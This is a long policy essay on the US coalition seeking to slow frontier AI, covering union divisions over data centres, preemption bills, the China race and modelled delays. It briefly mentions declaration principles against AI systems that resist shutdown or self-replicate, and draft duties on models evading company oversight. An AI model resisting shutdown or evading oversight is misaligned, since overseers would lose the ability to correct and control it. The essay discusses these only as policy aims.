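In the same month as the Senate vote, more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan to oppose the White House's own plan for AI. In the launch statement, published by the AI Now Institute, the groups ask for good jobs, clean energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from monopolies. They also say that workers, parents and others most affected should help decide where AI is used, and that these people might decide never to use some AI technologies. The president of National Nurses United objected to employers using patients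 as "guinea pigs", and a Memphis group complained about data centres. None of the best-known AI safety organisations is on the members' list, and the statement doesn't mention superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute tried to bring the two camps together. It held a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March. The declaration has 33 principles in five groups: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and companies' responsibility. Three of them could directly stop a developer from building a model. The first would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The second would forbid systems designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves without human direction, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The third would require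 a review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control. Much of the rest concerns issues such as chatbots that pose as human, addictive products and liability for harm.

This is a form of logrolling in which teachers' unions and evangelical leaders got principles on childhood and family, and the institute got their signatures under a ban on superintelligence. The signers include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. A signature is a much weaker commitment than a vote, though. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the principles on liability would need more detail before they could become policy. The long list of organisations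 also includes a travel agency and a maker of guitar pickups, so its length is a poor measure of the coalition's power.

In September the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly at a Washington hotel, and the list of speakers shows how wide the alliance had become. World Socialist Web Site, which considers the event a betrayal of the left, reported that Sanders, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke alongside Bannon, Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative who said that "God gave us dominion over this planet". The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations and a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout planned for 20 October. Humans First, a group led by the pro-Trump organiser Amy Kremer, ran a 35-stop bus tour against data centres.

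In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a narrower request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could grant the whole request without slowing anything yet, because the letter asked for the ability to slow down. The signers can't deliver many votes, but politicians can't easily claim that they don't understand AI.

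Other campaigners put pressure on candidates. Before the November elections, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Tech workers and unions had already started the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. It had $5 million, while pro-AI candidates had more than $100 million behind them (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). The super PAC targeted AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). This was a sensible use of so little money, which would not have changed the result in a safe district. If 300,000 people vote and a candidate leads by 2,000, she loses if 1,001 of her supporters switch to her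 opponent.

### The Great American AI Act

The preemption fight resumed in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more sophisticated proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

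In exchange, the draft would impose federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and handle the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also calls for audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

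The distinction between development and use divides the coalition. Larch's model training counts as development, so a state law limiting training runs would be void for three years, while a state law on deepfakes or on software that screens job applicants would remain valid. Most partners could therefore keep most of the rules they care about, but safety advocates would lose the state laws most useful to them and gain federal duties that don't limit training.

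Many partners opposed the draft anyway. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates objected. Safety groups also objected. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to loss of control but thought the draft offered too little to justify preemption.

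Some partners may have stayed because they doubted the line would hold. For example, a law requiring developers to disclose their training data protects artists and consumers, but it also regulates development, and Trahan's office said the draft would override California's version. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

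### A defeat on permits

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is a permitting law that matters to anyone who hopes to slow AI by limiting data centres. The Senate passed it in November 2026, and the House followed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, sending it to President Trump. An Associated Press report, MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), says the act tightens deadlines for federal environmental reviews, which now often take five years or more. It also exempts projects with little federal involvement and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval. The act aims to make data centres pay for the energy they use, which addresses a popular complaint about them, while making them easier to build.

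Local power over data centres may also shrink. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) argues that the act preempts "the few levers" that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies. The Associated Press describes mainly changes to federal reviews, but a county's power to refuse a building normally comes from state law. So a county could probably still refuse in many cases, but Larch would find it easier to get power plants and transmission lines approved for a site in a county that agreed.

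Sharing a platform can do little to bind speakers' votes. According to a roll call published by the campaign *No Dirty Data Center Deal*, Blumenthal and Blackburn, who had spoken at the Pro-Human Assembly, voted in November to move the permitting bill forward. So did Elissa Slotkin, who has called for a pause on AI. Josh Hawley was one of only two Republicans who voted against it. In the House, 46 Democrats supported the final bill, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). The AFL-CIO supported the bill and the NAACP opposed it. Environmental groups were split, according to NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Many supporters wanted cheaper electricity or clean-energy projects, so their votes don't show that they wanted faster AI.

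### What the coalition has passed

The coalition has been better at stopping Congress from weakening state rules than at passing new ones, but it has won some new laws. On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode co-sponsored both bills, and both included CalCompute. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws.

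Larch could comply with SB 53 and delay its successor model only by the time it takes to write the documents, if at all. Wiener probably won the governor's signature partly because the bill required much less than SB 1047 would have. People who want a slowdown may benefit later, because published plans and incident reports could give legislators evidence for stricter rules.

The partners have also won some of the laws they wanted. In 2025 Illinois banned therapy delivered by AI alone, and California required companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill backed by California's unions that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. None of these measures concerns the training of frontier models. The coalition's main success in restricting what AI companies need for research is the local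 limits on data centres, which companies can often avoid by building elsewhere.

The new Pro-Human AI Coalition is preparing for the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027, where most bills need only a simple majority and a governor's signature. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. A California law that limited the training of AI models would apply to all three, unless Congress preempted it or the companies moved their training elsewhere.

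## Where the coalition divides

Most of the coalition's members come from unions, but the unions disagree about data centres, the only thing AI researchers need that the coalition has managed to restrict. Construction unions want to build them, but unions of nurses, flight attendants and office staff expect employers to use the computers inside to monitor or replace their members. "There is no single voice for labor," says Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre, in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

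### Electricians and office workers

Data centres made up only 2.3% of American construction spending in spring 2026, although spending on them had more than quadrupled since 2020. About a third of the workers who build them belong to unions, three times the rate in construction as a whole, according to an industry survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). If spending is a fair guide to hours worked, data centres provide about 7% of union construction work.

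Some union branches depend on data centres far more. An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said they provided 60% of the work at her electricians' local, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). There is also less work of other kinds. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private non-residential construction spending, excluding data centres, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Data centres accounted for all of July's growth in non-residential construction.

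AI companies have turned this dependence into political support. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 unions with more than 3 million members. The announcement (NABTU, 2026) covers apprenticeships, but also "policy development" and "project entitlement", which means getting permission to build. In April the federation announced the first labour agreement under the partnership, for OpenAI's Stargate site in Michigan. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told its roughly 900,000 members in May to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centres. By October, electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance against moratoriums. Fortune (2026) reported that union members answered complaints about water and electricity more bluntly than company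 executives usually did, and a county board probably finds local electricians harder to ignore than a company's lobbyists.

Two union officials disagreed publicly about data centres. In August, Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26, which represents electricians around Washington, wrote in the New York Times that data centres were the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers. He argued that if unions refused the work, it would go to states where unions are weaker. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the Guardian that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

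Slaiman's point about jobs moving is also a problem for Turner. If Larch moves a planned data centre from Virginia to Texas, Virginia's electricians lose the work, but a Virginia office worker can still lose a job to a model running in Texas. Office unions therefore need a national limit, which the IBEW is lobbying against. The construction unions also have an advantage because their jobs exist now, while the loss of office jobs is mostly a forecast.

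The building trades unions' own members are less enthusiastic about data centres. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine locals that build them, and many worried about higher electricity bills, badly trained apprentices and their unions becoming outcasts in their own towns. Some spoke under false names because union officers don't want public criticism of the projects. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, argues that the building trades should keep organising rather than treat the boom as the answer to their problems. The organiser Stephen Lerner goes further in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) and urges the whole labour movement to side with the opponents.

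Public opposition has given unions and residents something to bargain with. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approvals of new data centres, that some 700 cities and counties have bans or pauses, and that a few senior construction-union officers have begun to compromise. A compromise would probably involve union labour, cleaner power and payments to the town, which might satisfy many of the people now blocking Larch's data centre without slowing AI research.

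### The AFL-CIO and the teachers

The AFL-CIO has both kinds of union among its members, so it avoids choosing between them. At its convention in June 2026 it adopted *Resolution 7* (2026), which attacks "Big Tech billionaires" and objects to companies training AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment. For data centres, the resolution calls for union labour, fair payment for energy and water, conditions on tax breaks, and faster permits for energy projects, but not a halt to construction. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, opposed a halt outright, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The federation's president, Liz Shuler, has called the conflict between workers and communities a "false choice".

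About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders at an event for his data-centre moratorium, but only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). National Nurses United endorsed the bill. The flight attendants' union had not formally endorsed it by June, although *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed the union among the bill's backers in August.

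The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 2 million members, has the most complicated position. Its president, Randi Weingarten, also stood with Sanders, but later said, "We did not call for the moratorium," and added that the union was deferring to the AFL-CIO. One of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, endorsed the bill. The AFT also runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with $23 million in funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Real News Network.

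In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (1 December 2026), Weingarten called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks. The pause would last until there were enforceable safeguards that outsiders had verified. She also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement, and said the academy's work must continue.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the academy teaches people to use existing tools and the pause concerns more dangerous ones. A pause on training also doesn't immediately take construction workers off job sites, so Weingarten can support it without coming into conflict with the electricians. The companies' money has evidently not stopped her from asking them to pause, though asking was less risky after Amodei himself had called for slower development.

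The arrangement might not last if a pause became likely. A company barred from training larger models would need fewer new data centres, so the construction unions would have a reason to oppose the pause as well as the moratorium. The AFT could then no longer support the pause while deferring to the AFL-CIO on the moratorium.

### Barnett's case against an alliance

Some people who fear superintelligence doubt that they should join such a coalition. The best-known argument is by Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In December 2022 artists were protesting against AI-generated images and raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends thought safety advocates should help, because they welcomed any delay to AI. Barnett (2022) disagreed in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He objected to campaigning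 for the artists' rules, though not to telling them that he also favoured delay, for other reasons.

He argued that progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that if a law restricts one, companies can keep advancing through the other two. The restriction also affects what kind of AI they build. Artists want to protect their income, so their rules would restrict the most dangerous research only by coincidence. In his example, a strict copyright law leaves developers with only public-domain material. The resulting model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and alignment researchers might lack the data they need.

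Barnett also worried that a bad law would be hard to replace. Congress sometimes leaves technology laws alone for decades; the main federal law on email privacy dates from 1986. If legislators thought they had dealt with AI by passing a copyright law, they might not return to the subject for years.

He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Allying with vaguely friendly groups would then be "desperate, but sensible", because there might be no time for anything better. Many more safety advocates now expect superintelligence within five years than did in 2022, and they can accept the rest of his argument and still join the coalition.

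Stephen Casper replied that hardly anyone proposed adopting the artists' whole programme, and that working together on a particular law was different. He thought most rules that made risky AI harder or less profitable to develop would slow it, and that a rule that hampered alignment research might still be worthwhile if it hampered dangerous research more. Lauro Langosco similarly recommended finding the groups' shared interests and campaigning only for those. On the other side, Quintin Pope feared that limits on training data would make it harder for AI to learn human values from what people write.

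David Manheim complained that advice about whom to ally with was too abstract to guide real decisions. Barnett conceded that he had been somewhat vague. He was not asking anyone to refuse all cooperation, but said he would not, for instance, fund the artists' lobbyist. Jaime Sevilla listed laws the artists might want. He thought mandatory labels on AI-generated content would be slightly good for safety, but was unsure about removing copyright protection from AI images or requiring consent for training data.

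This seems the right way to settle the question, because the same partner can support a useful rule and a useless one. If safety advocates refuse to talk to the artists, the artists will lobby for copyright law anyway, and the advocates will have no chance to add anything to it.

Partners may also leave once they have what they want. Understanding AI points out that people who stop a data centre near their homes may lose interest in AI's wider effects, and that factories making parts for data centres meet almost no opposition. But the actors' union, which won control over digital copies of its members in its 2023 strike, still supported SB 1047 the following year. A national union has staff who work on AI every year, whereas a residents' group may have little reason to exist after the developer withdraws.

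### A law for actors, privacy groups and neighbours

Suppose Congress passes an act with five clauses, each wanted by some coalition partner. Larch is preparing to train its successor model with 10^27 operations. The table shows how each clause would affect that training run.

| Clause | Main supporters | What Larch must do | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before copying a performer's voice or face | Actors | Block such copies in its products | None |
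| Consent and payment for copyrighted work used in training | Actors, writers, artists | Buy licences or leave the work out | Higher cost, perhaps some delay |
| No sale of AI for recognising faces in public | Privacy groups | Turn away some customers | None, apart from lost revenue |
| Deletion of personal data on request | Privacy groups | Filter the model's answers, or retrain it | Small or large, depending on the wording |
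| County veto over new data centres | Local campaigners | Build in willing counties | None for this model, possible delay for later ones |

The copyright clause affects training most directly. Suppose the successor needs 40 trillion tokens of text, including 10 trillion from work whose owners must consent. If all the owners accept $20 per million tokens, Larch pays $200 million, about 7% of its $3 billion research budget. Negotiations might take a few months, but Larch could start them before its chips were ready.

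If the owners refuse, Larch has 30 trillion tokens. It can still use all its computing power by making the model a third larger, according to the formula C = 6ND from the discussion of licences. The model would probably be somewhat worse than planned, and Larch could improve it by repeating good text or adding text written by other models. So the clause would make the successor more expensive or a little less capable, but wouldn't prevent it.

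The effect of the deletion clause depends on whether the law would let Larch filter the model's answers or require it to retrain the model. That wording could affect the pace of AI more than the other four clauses combined, but the privacy groups might be satisfied with either version.

No clause limits training compute or requires evidence that people can control the successor. A small company that makes audiobooks for blind readers would also need licences and voice consents, although nobody fears that its software will escape human control. If legal work cost $200,000, the company would lose a tenth of its $2 million budget to a law that barely slowed Larch.

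Safety advocates could ask for a sixth clause requiring a licence to train any model using more than 10^26 operations. Actors and local campaigners would lose nothing by it. But it would attract the AI companies' strongest opposition, and the bill's sponsors could drop it to save the other five clauses. In 2024, Newsom similarly signed the actors' bills and vetoed SB 1047.

To prevent this, safety advocates would have to refuse to support the act unless it includes the sixth clause. This works only if their partners need the advocates' votes, money or expertise to pass the rest. A law on performers' voices probably needs none of these. Advocates have more influence over rules their partners can't easily write themselves, such as tests of frontier models. They also have more influence before a bill is finished than after.

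### Does talk of extinction distract?

Safety advocates have an older quarrel with researchers who study the harm AI does now. In March 2023, after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models published a reply. They criticized the letter for focusing on hypothetical risks while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. Other critics added that warnings about superintelligence advertise the companies' products by making them sound powerful.

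*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and questions each one. The critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draws attention from present harms. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, that alone would not show that people paid less attention to bias or fraud. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

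*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested part of the claim, with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various dangers worried them.

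The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Samples of this size can reveal fairly small changes. For example, an experiment comparing two groups of 1,000 people would usually detect a fall from 70% to 64% in the share worried about bias. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about other problems.

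These findings are weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee has time for only a limited number of AI bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

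The fight over the Great American AI Act gives a rough idea of what happens in Congress. The leading safety groups refused to give up state laws that protect artists and consumers in exchange for the bill's federal duties on catastrophic risk. If they had accepted, the critics would have had a clear case of one concern displacing another.

Distraction may be a bigger risk for safety advocates than for their critics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and concluded that warnings of extinction mobilise people less than messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work in campaigning or communications and make their living from such advice, but their conclusion is consistent with what Hoes and Gilardi found about people's priorities. A safety group that follows the advice may recruit many people who want rules on jobs and chatbots, then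 struggle to persuade them to campaign for limits on AI training.

### Sharing a platform

Some people object to who is in the coalition. Joseph Kishore, writing for the World Socialist Web Site, argued that Sanders, Shuler and Weingarten gave legitimacy to the far right by appearing at the Pro-Human Assembly with Bannon and with Kremer, who organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also considered it hypocritical to denounce oligarchs at an event run by the Future of Life Institute, which started with $10 million from Elon Musk.

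On the right, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that favored it, and blamed it for the rush of state AI laws. A Republican who believes this will think that conservatives in the coalition are helping Anthropic lobby for those rules.

The left and safety advocates are also at odds. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them think companies exaggerate what AI can do, while safety advocates fear how much it can do. In February 2026 Pause AI held a protest in Britain with a left-wing group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the other group wasn't really cooperating.

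The two sides have opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam for Congress, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Both sides wanted stricter rules on AI, but Sanders's supporters also cared about wages, health care and money in politics, and they had little reason to forgive a super PAC that helped defeat their candidate.

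Groups can cooperate without appearing together. The unions and Republican governors who opposed preemption in 2025 made separate cases, and neither had to defend the other's opinions. To pass a bill, though, the groups have to agree on a text, and someone has to bring them together to negotiate it.

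## What happens where the rules do not reach

Even a law that the whole coalition supported would bind only the developers its government can reach. Opponents of American rules argue that American companies would slow down while less careful developers elsewhere, especially in China, caught up. The law might then delay superintelligence only briefly and put someone worse in charge of it. How strong this objection is depends on the size of the American lead and on how much of China's progress depends on American progress.

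### The delay a lead can buy

Suppose Larch is L months ahead of a foreign rival and both advance at speed 1. A new law then slows Larch's research to speed s but doesn't bind the rival. Larch's lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. If L is 6 and s is 0.5, this takes 12 months. Larch makes six months of progress in that time instead of twelve, so the law has delayed the most advanced AI by six months.

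A stricter or milder law would produce the same total delay. If Larch starts L months ahead of its rival and the law slows it to a fraction s of its former speed, it loses 1 − s months of progress each month for L/(1 − s) months, which comes to L. With a six-month lead, the rival would catch up in six months under a complete pause and in two years under a law that slowed Larch by a quarter, but either law would delay the most advanced research by six months. After that the rival is ahead, and its speed determines how fast the most advanced research moves.

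The delay is longer if the rival partly copies Larch, because the rival then slows down too. If its speed falls to r = 0.8, the gap shrinks by only 0.3 months each month. The rival catches up after 20 months, and the delay is 10 months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities in a way that helps to explain r. Some are homegrown, from China's own chips, researchers and data. Others come from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Suppose 60% of the rival's speed is homegrown and the other 40% rises and falls with Larch's speed. When Larch slows to half speed, r is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as in the example. The delay is then L divided by the homegrown share, or 6/0.6 = 10 months, and again it doesn't depend on s.

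| Larch's speed | Independent rival draws level after | Copying rival draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pause) | 6 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 0.75 | 24 months | 40 months |
| Delay gained in each case | 6 months | 10 months |

These calculations leave out a lot. They assume constant speeds, but AI that speeds up AI research could turn a six-month lead into a very large difference in ability. A rival that saw Larch slowing might spend more to overtake it, or might feel safe enough to slow down as well. If spies stole Larch's best model, most of its lead would disappear immediately. But a government could end the slowdown before the rival caught up. If Larch returned to full speed when its lead over an independent rival fell to two months, the law would have gained four months and Larch would still be ahead.

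### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April, the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

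A single release can make the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking. By late November, the gap looked more likely to widen, perhaps to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

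If the American lead is four to nine months, an American law could gain that much delay against an independent rival. If only 60% of the rival's progress is homegrown, the law could gain about 7 to 15 months. Nobody has measured that share, so the second range is only an illustration.

China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

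Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which American export controls make worse. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

China is less than a year behind despite having so few chips, partly because export controls restrict a whole industry more than they restrict any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. A company can gather enough chips for one big model, though it then has fewer for experiments and customers. Smuggling also helps. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese developers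 were using increasingly sophisticated kinds of distillation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

All this suggests that China would slow down if America did, and that Washington could slow it further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computers overseas. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its current speed, and Larch could slow by half without losing any of its lead. Selling China more chips would have the opposite effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028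 or 2029.

### Alexander and Krishnan on losing the race

In 2022 Alexander called China the biggest problem with fighting AI companies. By December 2025 he thought the danger was very small, at least for the rules then under discussion. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that the safety tests in bills like SB 53 might cost a company $25 million, while its next big model might cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay could raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He estimated another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

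America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so after paying 2% more for each training run, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as big. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. On that scale, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the lead by three to six days. Allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, by contrast, could cut the advantage to about twofold. He added that some safety rules might widen the lead, because better-protected data centres are harder for Chinese spies to steal from and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

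This argument defends SB 53 well, but it is a poor defence of heavy regulation, because rules that shorten America's lead by only a few days can't delay superintelligence by much more than that. Alexander accepted that much stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that the race would then be a relevant objection.

Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* agrees with most of Alexander's points but argues that he measured the wrong thing. Krishnan wrote that lawyers make up about 2.5% of Facebook's staff but slow the company by far more than that, because other people have to wait for them. Compliance work might also put off the talented young researchers whom AI companies want to hire. He expected rules to expand once an agency existed to enforce them, as he thought financial rules had after 2008.

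Krishnan didn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, but he is probably right that the delay is a bigger burden than their wages. Even so, Larch's lead would last a long time. If such delays slowed Larch by 10%, an independent rival six months behind would need five years to catch up. If superintelligence were two years away, Larch would lose about two and a half months of its lead by then.

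They also disagreed about what China wants. Alexander thought Beijing accepted being a year or two behind and hoped to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America did. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, similarly told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for human-level general AI. Krishnan replied that this could change quickly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved huge sums into industries it considers strategic. The chip shortage limits what extra money could achieve in the next two or three years, but China would be a faster rival than Alexander described if its government took superintelligence seriously.

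Losing would also matter much less if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Alexander pointed out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Krishnan similarly wrote that a country that loses the race ends up like Europe if AI is merely useful, but that "losing is forever" if AI becomes godlike. But winning a race to godlike AI is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built. The race objection is therefore most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive and alignment to be fairly easy.

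### Research that moves abroad

Larch might respond to an American law by moving its research abroad, much as it could get around a county's refusal by building elsewhere. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that data centres will go wherever chips and electricity are cheapest. The American company RSA made a similar move in 1999, when it set up an office in Australia to produce strong encryption software that US law restricted it from exporting. But a few programmers can write encryption software on ordinary computers, whereas Larch needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Congress can regulate what those companies do with their chips in other countries, and can stop Nvidia from selling new chips to anyone who helps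 Larch escape the law.

Researchers can move more easily than chips. If a pause left 200 of Larch's best people idle, a Gulf state with money and a large data centre might hire them. They would bring Larch's methods, which could save the new employer months of work, but they would have fewer chips than they were used to. Their departure would probably shorten the American lead without putting the new country ahead.

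### Research that moves into the military

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that the research might stay in America and move to the Pentagon. If safety advocates convinced the government that AI was the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, Landau-Taylor expected the government to develop it for military purposes, as it had done with such technologies "every time" in the past hundred years, probably with the same researchers. Advocates had already made this type of mistake once, Landau-Taylor argued, when their warnings about the power of AI interested investors and engineers in it. DeepMind's founder, for example, met his first investor at an event held by an institute that worked on AI risk.

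He gave no historical examples, but the history of nuclear weapons supports him. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one first. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which some members called a potential weapon of genocide. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

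Biology is a counterexample. In 1974 leading scientists warned that combining the genes of different organisms might create dangerous microbes, and the American government responded with safety guidelines for the research it funded. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a country that had nuclear ones. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspections that could have revealed it.

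The American government has not always built dangerous technologies, but it has tended to build one when it expected the technology to decide wars and feared that a rival would get it first. Any president who believed in superintelligence would see it that way. An official commission on relations with China has already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes.

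It is less clear that safety advocates would be to blame. AI companies advertise the power of their products, and Mythos's hacking ability would have interested the armed forces even if nobody had campaigned for regulation. But advocates who want a pause need to make sure it covers government laboratories. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An American pause with the same exemption could leave Larch's researchers doing similar work in secret, where outside safety researchers couldn't examine it.

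### A verified agreement with China

The obvious remedy is to bind China as well. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. It is a fictional history in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

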